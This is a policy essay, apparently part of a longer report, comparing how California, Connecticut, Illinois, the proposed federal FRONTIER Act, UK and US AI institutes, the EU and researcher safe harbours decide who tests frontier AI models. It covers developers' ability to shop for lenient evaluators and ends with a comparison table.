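Under a licensing scheme, a public body decides which evaluators qualify, and the developer hires one of them. California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs qualified staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses. Companies do not have to hire an IVO, but those that do may pay it market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

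Under the law, an IVO is supposed to be free of the company's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations. A veto over staff doesn't clearly breach that rule, since a company could reject one virologist and still leave her colleagues free to reach their own conclusions. The agency could still forbid such vetoes when it writes its criteria, because the law mentions "contractual safeguards" as a way to protect independence. But the agency must first convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the engineers may well want to keep the veto.

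Kalkar and colleagues report that California also passed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A register makes it easier to find out who audits AI systems, but it doesn't affect who gets the work.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state risk standards. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. California similarly makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, when someone sues over harm from an AI system. Companies that want a report to use in court have a reason to hire whoever is most likely to write a favorable one.

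Illinois made audits compulsory with SB 315, which the state's House passed by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Each large developer must hire its own auditor to check whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must be financially independent of the developer and competent, which includes having technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But Kalkar and colleagues list no body that designates auditors in Illinois, so the developer makes the first judgement about who is competent.

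The federal FRONTIER Act would make assessment compulsory and require some assessors to be licensed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it went to committee in the House of Representatives (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a third party, which wouldn't need a licence, to audit every year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. The IVO would examine dangers from models that the developer uses internally, so its work could cover a model before release.

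Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants would have to describe the qualifications of the staff they plan to use. A developer could impose security protocols on an IVO, but only reasonable ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verification rules give developers no right to approve individual assessors. A developer that refused an assessor would have to defend the refusal as a security protocol, and could be fined up to $1 million a day if it had denied the IVO access that the IVO reasonably needed.

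The IVO would therefore pick its own people, at least formally. But before signing a contract, a developer could ask several licensed IVOs whom they would send and hire the one whose team it liked best. This would give the developer much of the benefit of approving individual testers without a contract clause granting that right, and there would be no refusal to report.

The bill requires the yearly audit report to list everyone who worked on it, along with their conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. The IVO's six-monthly report covers more sensitive material but has no such list. It needs only the signature of a lead assessor, who certifies, among other things, that the IVO has no conflicts of interest.

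### Why a licence doesn't stop shopping

Licensing sets a minimum standard for evaluators, but a developer can still look for the most lenient one that meets it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-designated agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency went to another. Investors relied on these ratings, although many of the securities were backed by risky mortgages. Government designation didn't prevent this because the banks still chose the agency.

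Suppose, hypothetically, that a state licenses eight evaluators whose chances of finding a particular flaw run from 20% to 55% in steps of five points. An evaluator drawn at random would find the flaw 37.5% of the time on average, but the developer could hire the weakest, who finds it 20% of the time. If the state then strikes off everyone below 35%, the weakest remaining evaluator finds the flaw 35% of the time and a random choice 45% on average. The stricter licence helps a lot, but it removes three of the eight evaluators from a field that already has too few, and the developer can still hire someone worse than the average evaluator.

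The example assumes that the developer knows which evaluator is weakest. A real developer would have only an impression from published reports and conversations before signing. That may be enough, since the Gujarat plants' auditors also had reason to build a reputation for leniency.

The FRONTIER Act would make it harder, in some ways, for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator. An IVO would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a bad report and try another IVO. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The threat of revocation should discourage leniency, though an IVO would lose its licence only if someone discovered the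 failure. But the bill would also protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, and its verification section doesn't limit how often a developer may switch IVOs.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Like the licence rules in the bill, it would mostly punish lenient evaluators after the fact.

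The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary demand extra assessments, for instance to reproduce an IVO's findings, either by requiring the developer to obtain one or by requiring a licensed IVO to prepare one. The bill doesn't specify who would choose the IVO. If the Under Secretary could choose one that the developer hadn't hired, a developer that had sought out a lenient evaluator would risk a second opinion from a stricter one.

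### Testers whom the state appoints

Government institutes already choose their own testers. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, hire their own staff and decide who works on which model. No developer is known to have a veto over these choices, though the full terms of the institutes' agreements with developers aren't public. The institutes can also choose outside help, as the American institute did with Scale AI.

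Developers still control access to their models, so a developer that disliked an institute's team could give it the model later or allow it less time for testing. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary rush to release.

CAISI's position isn't secure either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a creation of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. An earlier federal draft, from June 2026, would have established it in law. Unless a law does so, a later secretary could reorganise it or change what its staff do.

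Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has obtained from the developer isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. It can appoint experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of a scientific panel for which it sought 60 people in 2025. The experts must know the field and be independent of every AI developer. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a remote connection or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

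Before demanding access, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its testing and safeguards, but Article 92 gives the developer no veto over the experts. The Act leaves the procedure for selecting them to separate implementing rules, which could conceivably let a developer object to someone with a conflict of interest.

Article 92 has limits as a way to test models before release. The Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, so it's doubtful whether the Commission could demand access to a model that the developer hasn't released and may never sell in Europe. The power is also a last resort, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to begin only on 2 August 2026.

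For routine testing, the EU relies on its code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The signatory appoints them. It can skip external evaluation if it has already established that a similar model is safe enough, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable.

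A developer that read "qualified" very strictly could hold a public call, reject every applicant and proceed without an external test, as long as it took the extra uncertainty into account. But the rejected applicants could at least say that they had applied. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The code doesn't settle who approves the individuals on an evaluator's team.

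Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can order a review of a firm by an outside "skilled person". According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the authority or the firm may appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator with the same power could let a developer choose its evaluator in ordinary years, but choose the evaluator itself after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

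### An independent body that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations but have no part in choosing the evaluator. In their scheme, an oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed fund administrator assigns them to companies. An IVO bids for a job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. Committee members, who serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts of interest, check each bid for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing, and compare prices only among the bids that pass. If several bids are good enough, the administrator rotates the work or holds a competition.

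The IVO would therefore pick its own people, and the committee would assess them as part of the bid. The oversight body, or a contractor it trusted, would run security checks on them. Anyone who held shares in the company, or whose immediate family did, would have to recuse themselves. Testers would also need a professional certificate. This might require them to pass proficiency tests hidden among their ordinary cases, a technique Kalkar and colleagues borrow from forensic science.

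The developer could challenge an assignment only over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications. The paper applies this rule to organisations, but it would work just as well for individuals. A developer could object that a tester held shares in a rival, but not that she wrote harsh reports. The paper also proposes a neutral arbitration authority to make final decisions in disputes over access to information, and that authority could also hear disputes over individual testers.

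Koivula and Tlaie (2025) had suggested a simpler version in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. An independent nonprofit would run a common fund that selects and pays assessors, who would have to move on after working with one company for a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference. However, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

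Pooling the money for testing does not by itself take the choice of testers away from developers. METR takes no fee from the developers it tests, but they still decide whether to invite it. A tester's independence also depends on whether developers can influence the people who make the assignments. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, but its review committees work independently of the sponsors.

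A trust could also protect testers from removal. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, through an irrevocable trust. The trust's legal entity holds the members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must consent before anyone ends a member's contract early. A similar trust could hold AI testers' contracts, so that a developer couldn't get a tester dismissed by complaining to her employer. This wouldn't make testers fully secure, since even the Oversight Board depends on Meta to put more money into its trust.

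The closest trial of assigned evaluators is the Gujarat experiment, which also changed how evaluators were paid and checked. Nobody appears to have tried assignment for frontier AI models. Developers could start without a law by asking a body such as the AI Evaluator Forum to assign them evaluators, and the White House Accord would allow it. But a developer could leave a voluntary scheme as soon as it received a team it disliked, so Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to make payment compulsory.

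### Researchers who apply to an outside judge

Licensing and assignment both begin with organisations, so a university biologist who wanted to test a model herself would first have to join one. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, researchers apply themselves. They apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

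To become a "vetted researcher", a researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and be able to keep the data secure. Her project must concern systemic risks and need the data she asks for, and she must promise to make the results public free of charge. If she meets these conditions, the coordinator asks the platform for the data.

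The platform then has 15 days to request a change, but only if it doesn't have the data or if releasing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide. These grounds don't allow the platform to object to the choice of researcher.

This procedure has produced few results so far because its detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025. The early enforcement cases concern a different part of Article 40, which covers public data and generally has researchers apply to the platform itself. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this process too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. These cases don't show how well the coordinators choose, but they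 suggest that companies are poor judges of applications to study them. Public posts are also far less sensitive than an unreleased AI model.

A similar procedure for AI would let a biologist apply for access to a model through a public body, which would judge her application by fixed criteria. The developer could dispute which version of the model she received or ask her to work on its premises, but it could not object to her as the tester. A contested request could take a month, so the public body would need to keep a list of people it had already vetted.

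The requirement to belong to a research organisation would also shut out some good testers, such as Labenz. A tester needs more from a developer than a researcher needs from a platform, because the developer has to run the model for her, fix it when it breaks and explain odd results.

### Testers whom nobody picks

A safe harbour like the one researchers asked AI companies for in 2024 removes selection. Its strongest form would be legally binding. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to adopt targeted safe harbours for testers who follow established good practice. The EU's code of practice already contains something similar for models on the market. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, to publish criteria for assessing their applications, and not to retaliate against them for their tests or findings if they behave responsibly.

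Safe harbours don't help outside testers examine an unreleased model. They remove the penalty for using access that testers already have, and before release outside testers have none unless the developer grants it. They could otherwise get in only by hacking the developer, which no sensible safe harbour would excuse. A law could require the developer to provide access, but someone would still have to decide who gets it.

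After release, an uninvited tester can test only what the public can use, safeguards included. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few results to draw reliable conclusions. She may find a jailbreak, but she would struggle to check a developer's claim about how much its helpful-only model could help someone make a weapon.

A safe harbour can still put some pressure on the people who test before release. If an approved team reported that a safeguard held, and uninvited testers got past it in the first week after release, readers would trust that team's next clean report less. The developer would then have a reason to approve better testers.

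### Capacity, politics, delay and security

Opponents of these schemes doubt that governments have the staff to run them. One commentary on the federal bill is titled *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licences and which changes to a model count as substantial. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the first licence goes to an IVO with room for a client, or later for companies that qualify later. If an understaffed office never issued a licence, this requirement would never take effect.

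The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, replies that private IVOs would supply the expertise and capacity, while the Department of Commerce would set the licensing criteria. That answers the objection for licensing. Assigning evaluators takes more work, because someone has to read bids and know which team suits which model, but it would probably still take far fewer people than testing the models. A committee that assigned evaluators to the handful of developers above the bill's highest threshold would have few decisions to make each year. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many of the bodies in their scheme don't exist yet and propose phasing in the requirements.

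Officials who choose testers may also have favourites. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who could refuse or revoke an IVO's licence. Many evaluators have staff who once worked for developers, so an official who disliked a particular evaluator could apply the requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry strictly to that one and loosely to others. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would give the state's attorney general, an elected politician, the power to license IVOs.

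The FRONTIER Act contains some protection against this. The licensing rules would go through public consultation and provide for expert panels to advise on issuing and revoking licences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the industry. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest that a body outside government could make the choice, much as a nonprofit accredits American engineering degrees. That would distance the choice somewhat from politicians, but someone would have to appoint the body's board, and developers would have good reason to lobby for friendly members.

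A neutral chooser must also choose from the same small pool of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology that found evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and schools of thought about AI risk. A committee that picks three like-minded teams removes the developer's influence but adds little variety. Training people from other fields would help but takes years.

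Delay is a serious problem for schemes that choose an evaluator separately for each model. Leading developers average about two months between releases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A committee that took four weeks to invite and compare bids would use up about half of that time before testing began. It could instead assign an evaluator to a developer for a fixed term, say two years, to test every model released in that period. The evaluator would get to know the developer's systems better, but it would also have longer to grow attached to the company, so the term would need a firm end.

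Developers can fairly say that they would bear the loss from a security breach if someone else chose a careless tester. Besides the staff checks already described, Kalkar and colleagues would strip an IVO of its designation for mishandling secrets and expose it to legal action. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require on-site review and forbid copying during the yearly audits. These measures would not stop a tester from remembering what she saw. But an outside chooser, unlike any single developer, would see all the assignments and could avoid sending a tester straight from one company to its closest rival.

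Whoever chose the testers might not know what a developer knew privately about a particular candidate. The developer could submit that evidence as a documented objection to whoever hears disputes. It could then still keep out a dangerous person, but could no longer reject someone without explanation.

American developers may resist compulsory schemes. The Washington Examiner reports that the auditing rules in the June draft drew some pushback from the industry. The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new auditing duties on frontier developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names Illinois's law among those this clause targets. If the act passed, Illinois's first compulsory audits, due in 2028, might never happen. The table shows who would choose the testers under each scheme and whether the scheme covers models the public can't yet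 use.

| Scheme | Who picks the organisation | Who picks the people | What say the developer keeps | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors; the developer hires, if it wants to | The IVO, subject to its contract | Whether to hire, and whom | Only if the developer agrees |
| Connecticut's pilot | The state approves up to five IVOs; companies take part voluntarily | No known rule | Whether to take part | Only if the developer agrees |
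| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, from competent and financially independent auditors | No known rule | Which auditor to hire | Indirectly, since the audit concerns the company's compliance |
| Proposed FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary licenses IVOs; the largest developers must hire one | The IVO, though the developer can compare teams before hiring | Which IVO to hire, and narrow security protocols | Yes, if the developer uses them internally |
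| UK AISI and CAISI | The government | The institute | Whether, when and for how long to give access | Yes, by agreement |
| Article 92 of the EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission appoints independent experts | A dialogue beforehand, but no veto | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice | The developer, from qualified evaluators | No known rule | Which evaluator to appoint, or none if it finds nobody suitable | Yes |
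| Assignment by a third party (proposal) | An independent committee | The IVO, in a bid that the committee assesses | Documented objections over conflicts or qualifications | Yes, if the law requires it |
| Application on the model of the Digital Services Act | None needed beyond the researcher's own institution | A public regulator, from those who apply | Objections to the access, not the person | Not under the present law, which covers platform data |
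| Legal safe harbour | Nobody | The testers themselves | Control over which versions the public can use | No |
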